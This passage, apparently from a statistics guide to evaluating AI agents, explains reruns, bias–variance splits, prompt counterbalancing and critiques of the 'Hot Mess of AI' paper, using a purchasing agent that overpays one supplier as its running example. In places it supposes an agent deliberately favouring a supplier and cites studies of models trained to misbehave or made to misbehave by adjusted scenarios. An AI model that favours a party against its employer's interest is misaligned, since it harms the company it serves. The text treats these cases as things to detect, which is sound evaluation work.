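By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which happens only 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

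n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The investigator needs 432 runs under each condition, or 864 in all. With only 100 runs per condition, a real doubling from 5% to 10% would reach significance only about 27% of the time. Telling 5% from 7.5% takes nearly 1,500 runs per condition. Larger differences take fewer, but Harrison's comparison of 15% with 5% would still have needed 138 students in each group.

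The investigator should also fix the number of runs beforehand. Someone who keeps adding runs until the difference passes 1.96 standard deviations will often reach that threshold by chance.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun did a similar calculation for their games, with a more cautious formula that holds whatever the true rates are. To detect that one model beats another 57% of the time instead of 50%, they would have needed 356 games between the two. Each pair had played 10 to 18 games of each type, so the researchers made no claims about individual pairs and rated each model on its combined results against all its opponents.

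These formulas assume that the runs are independent examples of whatever the investigator wants to know about. Running one order 432 times would give a good estimate of the agent's error rate on that order but very little information about its error rate on others.

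## Running the same case many times

Once an investigator has confirmed a deviation, the simplest test is to run the same case again. If the agent picked the more expensive supplier through an unlucky random draw, it will often pick the cheaper one next time, but if it misreads a currency or prefers supplier A, it will mostly repeat its choice. The investigator restores everything the agent saw the first time, including the sequence of the quotes, starts each run afresh and stops any purchases from reaching the suppliers. Thirty runs of one purchase order show how often the agent repeats its choice on that order.

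### Squared bias and variance in one decision

Score the correct choice as 0 and the wrong one as 1, and suppose the agent makes the wrong choice with probability p. A single run has a squared error of 0 or 1, so the average squared error is p. The agent's average score is also p. Since the target is 0, the bias is p and the squared bias is p². Variance makes up the rest:

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

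variance share = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

| Chance of the wrong choice | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29/30 | 0.967 | 0.934 | 0.032 | 3% |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 90% |

For a single decision between two options, the variance share is therefore the chance of choosing correctly. An agent that deliberately overpays one time in ten has a variance share of 90%, the same as an agent that errs at random one time in ten, so a high share cannot rule out rare but deliberate misbehaviour.

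An agent can vary between runs without making a mistake. In the bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved, a player holding a 1 should claim a 6 half the time, so a perfect player would behave differently from run to run.

For a whole set of cases, the variance share is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors:

variance share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ = 1 − Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

The last fraction is the chance that a failure picked at random from a log will happen again on a rerun. Case *i* appears among the failures in proportion to pᵢ, and then fails again with probability pᵢ. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of failing on each of 100 orders, and another always fails on ten of them and never on the rest. Each will fail about ten times in a single pass. But if we rerun an order that failed, the first agent has a 10% chance of failing again and the second is certain to, so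 their variance shares are 90% and zero.

Real agents can combine the two patterns. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an Anthropic Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores, and nearly all of this run-to-run variation came from a minority of tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across runs, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that varied.

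Thirty runs give only a rough estimate for one case. If an agent repeats an error in 27 of 30 runs, the true error rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%, and if it does so in 15, from 33% to 67%. An error with a 5% chance on each run has a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. The number of runs also affects the split. With R runs, putting the observed rate into p(1 − p) understates the variance by a fraction 1/R on average, which is negligible at 30 runs but is half the variance at two.

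### How *The Hot Mess of AI* measured models' errors

In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory" of intelligence, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less well a single goal explains its behaviour. His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 animals, well-known humans, institutions and AI models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence, meaning how far they seemed to pursue one consistent set of goals. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and some may have ranked an entity lower just because it had many goals or its goals were hard to understand.

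Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured errors instead of relying on these impressions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, collecting at least 30 answers per question.

| Task | Correct outcome | What differed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | The right option | Random draws and the sample questions shown in the prompt |
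| Repairing real software (500 tasks from SWE-bench) | Passing the unit tests, which each check one part of the program | Random draws |
| Questions about a model's own attitudes, for example to being disconnected | The answer that fits the desired safety property | Random draws |

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten sets of sample questions, with three answers per set, so the variance in these results includes some prompt sensitivity as well as sampling noise. On the software tasks, the team used squared error for each unit test, which is the calculation above with p as the chance of failing that test.

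For multiple-choice questions, the main results use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *b* is from another, *a*:

D(a‖b) = Σ_c a(c) log[a(c) / b(c)]

On each run, the model gives a distribution *f* over the options. It either states a probability for each option or picks one letter, which counts as a probability of 1. Let *y* put all its probability on the correct option. The average error then splits into

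E[−log f(correct option)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

The first term is the bias, the distance from the correct answer to the model's central answer f̄. The second is the variance, the average distance from the central answer to the individual ones. To find f̄, the researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities, convert the averages back from logarithms and rescale them so that the results sum to 1. Zero has no finite logarithm, so they replace zero probabilities with about 10⁻¹².

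Calculating the results with squared error on the probabilities gave similar patterns. A check with 100 answers per question suggested that 30 were enough for averages over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily for individual questions. An investigator who wants to explain one deviation may therefore need more than 30.

### Longer reasoning went with more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the model wrote before answering, and software tasks by how many actions it took, then divided them into equal groups. The variance share rose with length on all the tasks, which they call their most robust finding.

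Difficulty could be responsible, since the models also did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest. A harder question with two options has a higher p and therefore a lower variance share, but a harder set of questions could still have a higher share overall. A model's few errors on easy questions may come mostly from questions it always gets wrong, while a harder set contains many that it answers correctly only some of the time. Similarly, *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes that research agents' results should vary most at the edge of their ability, because every run finds the same solution on much easier tasks and fails in the same way on much harder ones.

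Hägele and colleagues also held difficulty fixed by comparing runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had a clearly higher variance share on both GPQA and SWE-bench.

The structure of the questions could still produce this result. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer answers would then vary more, whichever model wrote them. Early mistakes could also make answers longer, because a run that goes wrong may need more steps to reach any answer.

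Another of the team's experiments is evidence against the idea that thinking longer itself causes the scatter. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Raising the budget is also a way to test whether an agent stopped thinking too soon.

Early random choices may also make an agent's runs differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that runs of the same task diverge early and that the difference carries through later steps, so longer runs vary more. If a purchasing agent happens to start with supplier A's delivery times and then builds a consistent case for A, someone reading only that transcript could mistake the result for a settled preference, because only a rerun would show that it began with a random draw.

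### Larger models gave mixed results

The team's results on model size are less clear. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest group, this share also rose with size for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

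*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that larger models had an unchanged or lower variance share in most of the paper's experiments, and that the abstract emphasises the exceptions. The research team's revised blog post describes the relationship between model size and variance share as "inconsistent".

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that the KL measure itself can produce a rise. The size comparisons use single-letter answers, so the central answer f̄ puts nearly all its probability on the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is almost zero and nearly all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues illustrated this with invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column below uses squared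 error for the same answers.

| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Variance share (KL) | Variance share (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 89% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 99.7% | 58% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 94% | 50% |

Over a whole benchmark, the KL share is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Questions that a small model always gets wrong add only to the number of wrong answers. If a larger model always gets them right, they drop out of the calculation and the variance share rises, even if the larger model also changes its answers less often.

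Squared error has a milder form of the same problem. If a model's error rate on every two-option question falls from 30% to 10%, variance's share of its error rises from 70% to 90%. But the chance that two runs disagree, which is 2p(1 − p) for error rate p, falls from 42% to 18%.

Graham and colleagues recalculated the team's raw data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. Larger models were therefore more consistent overall, even where inconsistency made up a larger share of their remaining error. This criticism weakens the results on length less, because the main GPQA figures for Sonnet 4 and the o-series models use stated probabilities and the software tasks use squared error.

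### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a small experiment in which they knew the intended goal exactly. They wrote a program that takes small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The program produced 20,000 paths from random starting points. The researchers trained language models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to write the program's next step as a string of digits. In the test, each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions.

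Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

The variation in this experiment came from the different starting points, not from repeated runs of the same case. The models always wrote the most probable digit, so running one again from the same point would give the same path.

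The LessWrong critique makes a more basic objection, that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a tendency to pursue something else. The smallest models consistently missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, and nobody would say they wanted to end up somewhere else. One of the researchers replied that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that inability can cause one. That is a defensible use of the word, but it means we can no longer infer a wrong goal from a consistent error.

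The paper does divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part, bias_mesa, is the model's average departure from the objective it was trained on. The second, bias_spec, is the departure of that objective from what its developers intended. Suppose the purchasing company rewards only money saved, but also wants its supplies to arrive on time. An agent that always buys from a cheap supplier that delivers late has bias_spec but no bias_mesa. If the agent consistently overpays supplier A, that is bias_mesa, whether it misreads euros as dollars or has the goal of giving A business. The division therefore separates badly chosen rewards from other causes of bias, but it does not separate inability from a goal.

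Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful bias_spec. They expect it to be the largest source of error wherever developers reward the wrong thing, because the other two sources should shrink as models become more capable.

### What the variance share says about risk

The name of the measure caused much of the dispute. Hägele and colleagues originally called the variance share "incoherence", which suggests a confused agent that cannot carry out a plan. The critique pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A member of Hägele's team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The blog post still suggests that future failures may resemble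 industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals the AI was not trained to pursue, but it now calls the results only "a piece of evidence" for this.

Another objection in the critique was that a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would not obviously be reassuring. One of the researchers answered that such a model would be safer because any unwanted goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. This would follow if the variance came from switching between goals. But in a decision with two options, any rare act has a high variance share, even if the same goal lies behind it every time, so an investigator can learn only how rare the act is from the share.

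Hägele and colleagues also tested how averaging changes the share. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E while the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts for independent runs:

variance share after averaging = (variance / E) / (squared bias + variance / E)

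If squared bias and variance start out equal, averaging five answers lowers variance's share of the error from 50% to 17%, and averaging 32 lowers it to 3%. Averaging is harder to apply to actions because an agent cannot undo many of them.

### Repeated runs of newer models

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025 or earlier, and the blog post calls them frontier models as of summer 2025. Researchers have since run newer models repeatedly, but they measured consistency differently.

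*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave models five attempts at each of a set of difficult programming tasks.

| Model | Typical spread between runs of one task (standard deviation) | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3 points | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.6 points | 47 | 9 |

Claude Fable 5.1 varied even more within tasks, by 16.9 points, yet its overall score was the most stable because the differences averaged out. A steady overall score is therefore poor evidence that an agent treats each case consistently. Consistency has also improved slowly by some measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared 15 models and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while capability rose rapidly.

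Graham and colleagues obtained a more favourable result by excluding two innocent reasons for variation. A question may be ambiguous, so that different runs read it differently, or the model may be indifferent between the answers. They wrote 175 short questions that were meant to avoid both, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home, and sampled each model 20 times per question. Another model sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, the spread is

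H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

and exp(H) is the effective number of positions the model takes. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 1.06 positions per question. The researchers had switched off most of the newer models' reasoning, so the experiment does not test the effect of length. They also warn that a low spread does not prove a model coherent.

The same test also showed inconsistency in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 different positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. An investigator who looked only at how often this model gave harmful answers might wrongly conclude that it has a stable malicious goal.

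Other recent work finds errors that recur. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing agents, posed each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. For a Gemini model, the ratio was 10.7. *MortarBench* concludes that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors, but differences in difficulty between questions could also produce ratios like these. For example, a model that answered 10% of questions by flipping a coin and made random errors 1% of the time on the others would have a ratio of 11.8 without holding any false beliefs.

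When many wrong answers are possible, repeating the same one is stronger evidence against noise than just failing again. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to report a sequence of eight colours from an image of tangled paths. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time. Independent guesses would almost never match. The purchasing agent has only two suppliers to choose from, so its wrong choices always match, and the investigator has to rely on how often they recur.

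### Rerunning the purchasing agent's large-gap errors

The investigator now takes the 50 orders on which the agent overpaid by $100 and reruns each one 30 times. The 46 errors that favoured supplier A each recur in at least 27 of the 30 runs. The four that favoured supplier B recur in about half.

If every large-gap order where A cost more had the same 18.4% chance of error, the 46 errors would have recurred in only five or six of the 30 runs on average. That kind of sampling noise cannot explain the errors, because the agent reliably gets these orders wrong.

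Even if each of the 46 recurred in exactly 27 runs, the variance share for all 50 orders would be only about 12%:

(46 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (46 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) = 5.14 / 43.4 ≈ 0.12

The earlier calculation for the 500 large-gap orders attributed 93% of the error to noise. It counted differences between orders as noise because nobody could predict which orders the agent would get wrong. The reruns show that the agent gets mostly the same orders wrong each time, so the investigator can now look for what those orders have in common.

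For the four orders with errors that favoured B, the error rate fell from 100% in the original log to about 50% in the reruns, although the orders had not changed. It fell because the investigator had selected orders that went wrong the first time. *Propensity Inference* (2026) warns about this effect, called regression to the mean, in experiments on misbehaviour. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove a threat to the model, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Any later test on the purchasing agent should therefore use the rerun rates as its baseline. The investigator should also rerun some of the 450 orders that went right, because if four orders with even odds went wrong the first time, about four others like them probably went right by luck.

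*Latent Coherence* (2026), which checks whether models' probability judgements fit together as probability theory requires, measures separately whether errors persist and whether they all point the same way. A model can err persistently on every question and still show no overall tilt, if it errs upwards on some and downwards on others. If the purchasing agent's 46 persistent errors had been split evenly between the suppliers, the investigator would have had little reason to suspect a preference for either. But all 46 favour A, so a preference remains possible.

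*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses repeated runs from 11 families of models. It attributes failures to a lack of capability when a model always fails a task, and to unreliable execution when it sometimes passes. For the 46 orders, consistent failure isn't enough to conclude that the agent lacked capability, because an agent that wanted to favour A would repeat its choices as reliably as one that misread the prices. So would an agent that always accepted the first quote on the page, since all 30 runs of an order showed the same page.

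## Changing the wording and order of the prompt

To tell whether the agent prefers supplier A or habitually takes the first quote, the investigator now has to change the page the agent reads.

Answers that are stable across reruns can still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) used two prompts with similar meanings to ask models for the top 20 genes from the same borderline set. Some models' two lists barely overlapped, even when each prompt gave highly stable results on reruns. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which formatting and small spelling errors changed models' output.

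In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording adds to ordinary sampling noise. Four older models answered 402 questions from three benchmarks, five times in each of seven equivalent wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wording changed. On one benchmark, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. Using a different wording for each of five attempts also lowered the chance that all five succeeded, by up to 11 percentage points. Rerunning a single prompt can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

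### Counterbalancing what should not matter

The investigator first lists features of the prompt that should not affect the choice, such as the order of the options, their labels, the format and the exact wording. The investigator then counterbalances these features, which means giving each option every position and label equally often. With two suppliers, A comes first in half of the runs and B comes first in the other half.

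Counterbalancing stops position from tilting the average, but the average alone doesn't reveal whether position mattered. For that, the investigator tests whether all the variants share one choice probability. Suppose there are V variants with n runs each, the agent chooses A at rate p_v under variant v, and the average rate is p̄. The chi-square statistic is

χ² = n Σ_v (p_v − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

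If the agent is equally likely to choose A under every variant, this number averages about V − 1. With two variants, it exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time; with twelve, that threshold rises to 19.7. An agent that chose A in 28 of 30 runs with A listed first, and in 2 of 30 with B listed first, would score 45. An agent that flipped a coin would also choose A about half the time overall, but it would typically score about 1.

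*Brittlebench* (2026) separates the same effects by splitting the variance. If Y is the outcome, D the item and P the version of the prompt, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|D]) + E[Var(E[Y|D,P] | D)] + E[Var(Y|D,P)]

The three terms measure differences between items, the effect of the prompt on a given item, and variation between runs of the same prompt. For a single order, the agent that always takes the first quote and the agent that flips a coin both have a variance of 0.25. This variance is entirely in the prompt term for the first-quote agent and entirely in the run term for the coin-flipper.

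An investigator with a fixed number of runs can estimate the average rate more precisely by spreading them over several wordings. With V wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the average rate is σ_P²/V + σ_R²/(Vn), where σ_P² comes from wording and σ_R² from sampling. Wording contributes all of σ_P² to the variance if the investigator runs one wording sixty times, but only a twelfth of it with five runs of each of twelve wordings.

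### Six models playing matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) applied this procedure to a game that calls for unpredictable choices. The players were three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In each game, two players choose at the same time. Each cell below gives their prizes as multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

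| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p on average from Left and 1 + p from Right. These averages are equal only at p = 1/2, and at any other p Column could profit by always choosing the better side. So in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time, however large k is. By the same reasoning, Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

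Foster wrote 12 variants of each decision by using three pairs of letters to name the actions, swapping which letter named which action, and listing the actions in both orders. The downloadable models gave 40 valid replies per variant and the commercial models gave 10, each in a new conversation.

At k = 2, neither action is better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either of theirs. When the models reasoned before answering as Row, they nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, Qwen in 1,432, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360. The models still chose Top about half the time, because it came first in half of the variants. Foster points out that the pooled rate at k = 2 has to be one half, since swapping both players' actions gives the same game, so matching the equilibrium there is not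 evidence that the models were playing it.

At k = 4, the pooled rate could have been different, but it still did not show the fixed choices. These figures are for a base prize of $100.

| Model | Action counted | Equilibrium | Pooled rate | Rate when listed first | Rate when listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, answering immediately | Top | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron, with reasoning | Left | 25% | 48% | 92% | 3% |
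| Gemini, with reasoning | Top | 50% | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8, with reasoning | Top | 50% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Gemma matched the equilibrium exactly without randomising. With only ten replies per variant, the chi-square test can miss a real difference, as it may have done for Gemini. It found no significant difference across the 12 variants, but Gemini chose Top in 44 of 60 replies that listed it first and in 30 of 60 that listed it second. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. However, this comparison was picked out of a large table afterwards, so it is only suggestive. An investigator who suspects that listing order matters should plan the comparison beforehand.

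Labels can affect a model's choices even when order does not. Nemotron's immediate answers favoured the first-listed letter 49.9% of the time, but it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was called Z than when it was called W.

With reasoning, all six models also responded to their own prize, k, when playing as Row. Foster regressed the choice of Top on the logarithm of k and found slopes of 0.33 to 0.36, where equilibrium predicts zero. A slope of 0.35 means that raising k from 2 to 8 adds about 49 percentage points to the rate of choosing Top (0.35 × ln 4). At k = 8 the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% rate among people in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt.

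This deviation persisted when the letters and order were changed, so it is not an accident of presentation. It may not reflect a goal either. If a player expects the opponent to choose at random, Top earns (k + 1)/2 base prizes on average and Bottom earns 1.5, so Top is the best reply whenever k is above 2. The models also did not simply fail to find the equilibrium. Foster read 28 replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all of them worked out the equilibrium correctly before settling on one action. One Gemma reply compared equilibrium play to flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

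### Carrying out a stated probability

A model can miss the equilibrium by choosing the wrong probabilities or by failing to carry out the right ones. To test only the second, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose, for example, J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4. Foster used nine values for the stated probability, from 1/100 to 99/100.

With reasoning, the models almost always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini did so every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the instructions would have produced about 166 such replies. At equal probabilities, Gemini chose the letter named in the instruction 51% of the time overall, but 35% when that letter came first and 67% when it came second.

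Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide how to use it. The average error across the nine probabilities fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce. The tool therefore enabled the models to act with about the probability they were given.

The tool helped the models less with choosing a strategy in the game. Haiku used it in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, and its response to its own prize hardly changed. Nemotron used it in most decisions but still played Left as Column 31% of the time at k = 8, where the equilibrium rate is 12.5%. An opponent who had studied earlier replies could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. Raising the temperature did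 not work as a replacement for the tool, because it pushed immediate answers towards a 50-50 split even where the equilibrium split was different.

Showing the models their earlier choices created a new problem, because five of them switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions when told to choose evenly. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce that split in only about 12 of the 48. A purchasing agent that could see its past orders might likewise split its orders between the suppliers, so each rerun should start with the history the original run had and nothing from the other reruns.

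### Being right on every variant

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined repeated runs with changes of wording on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They averaged 86% when a family counted as correct only if four answers to each of its four prompts were all correct.

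The best models' errors appear to have mostly recurred on the same prompts. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. If each prompt instead always worked or never worked, with the same 97% average, a model would pass about 0.97⁴, or 89%. The measured pass rate was 86%, much closer to the second figure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs.

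Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability rarely explains why models fail these tasks. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. However, different models often failed the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failed runs, compared with 11 across the other three. That variant was probably harder, and some variants also changed the correct answer, so not all of the inconsistency comes from superficial wording. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

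### Position effects in shopping agents

Shopping agents differ in which position they favour. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano had a 90-point preference for the first-listed product, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had a 35-point bias against it. When the products' ratings and prices matched, 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order and typically favoured the product they viewed second. Allouah and colleagues found that position also mattered when agents received the products as plain data instead of a picture of a web page. Because the bias varies between models, an investigator has to test the agent in question and cannot apply a correction from another model.

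Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of being listed first as a percentage of price. They showed models two nearly identical products, counterbalanced the order, and raised one product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models that responded strongly to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which barely responded to price.

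Even a counterbalanced average can be inaccurate for both positions. When one product carried the message "Only a few left in stock", GPT-4o tolerated a price premium of 6.1% if that product came first and 0.9% if it came second. The pooled estimate was 1.6%, well below the midpoint of 3.5%. An investigator should report the result for each position as well as the average.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

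At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable token at every step. Outputs still vary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores when the server is busier. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from that choice.

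The company asked a Qwen3 model for 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that in reasoning models, a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought.

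One run per layout is too few, even at temperature zero. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same wording at that temperature differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. If an agent switches suppliers once after a change of layout, the cause may be the server rather than the layout.

### When wording carries information

A change of wording is irrelevant only if it gives the agent no reason to choose differently. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information-equivalent when a speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the listener's decision. Two descriptions can state the same fact without being information-equivalent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue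 that responding differently to such descriptions is not an error. They report that people often see nothing unreasonable in doing so, even after reading arguments on both sides.

Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o tolerated a 22% higher price for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for a matching pair described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They conclude that the model responded to the statement's form, not its information. But a seller who mentions returns may have a reason to, and a buyer could sensibly treat that as a warning. The model showed no preference between a percentage and the equivalent fraction, neither of which gives such a warning. Its response also depended on relevance, since a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth about 20% of the price on headphones but only 2% on a coffee machine.

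Wording that changes what the agent believes its employer wants is informative for the same reason. If the purchasing agent stops overpaying when the instruction changes from "choose a suitable supplier" to "choose the cheapest supplier", it had probably misunderstood the task. Because this change reveals something about the agent's beliefs, it should not be counted as just another paraphrase. Højmark and colleagues relied on such an effect when they changed what a model believed about its grader.

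The order of a list can carry information too. Some companies put their approved suppliers at the top, so an agent that favours the first name might be making a reasonable guess. The investigator can test this by stating in the prompt that the order is random. If the agent still favours the first supplier, it is not drawing a sensible inference from the order.

### Swapping the suppliers

The company's catalogue lists suppliers alphabetically, so A came first on every order. The investigator takes the 46 orders on which the agent reliably overpaid A by $100 and reruns each one 30 times with B listed first. On 40 of them, the agent still chooses A in at least 27 runs. On the other six, it chooses A in at most three runs and otherwise buys from B, the cheaper supplier.

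Testing 46 orders at the usual 5% level would flag about two by chance even if position never mattered. Dividing the 5% by 46 to correct for this raises the chi-square cutoff from 3.8 to about 10.7, and each of the six orders has a chi-square value of at least 38. If the investigator had shuffled the suppliers from the start and looked only at the average, the choices in these six orders would have looked random, because A would have won about half the time.

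The swap may have moved some errors instead of removing them. With B listed first, the agent could make new mistakes among the 250 orders where B costs $100 more, so the investigator should rerun those too. Errors split evenly at the $10 gap, so the agent is unlikely to lean towards the first supplier in general. Position probably matters only on certain orders, perhaps those with unusually long quotes.

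The investigator also rewords the instruction without changing its meaning and puts the quotes in a table, and the agent still chooses A on the same 40 orders. The agent could be misreading A's currency or trying to give A business, and either could explain the 40 remaining errors because a new layout would change neither. Renaming the suppliers does not belong in this check because it tests a suspected motive. A supplier's name is irrelevant to the price, but it would matter to an agent that wanted to favour A.

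## Fitting a model of noisy choice

Reruns and swapped layouts showed which of the purchasing agent's errors recur, but neither test considered how much money each error wasted. An agent that is merely noisy should waste $100 much less often than it wastes $10. With a model of noisy choice, the investigator can calculate how much less often and compare that prediction with the agent's log.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

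The Boltzmann-rational model makes the probability of an action *a* grow exponentially with its payoff U(a):

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b))

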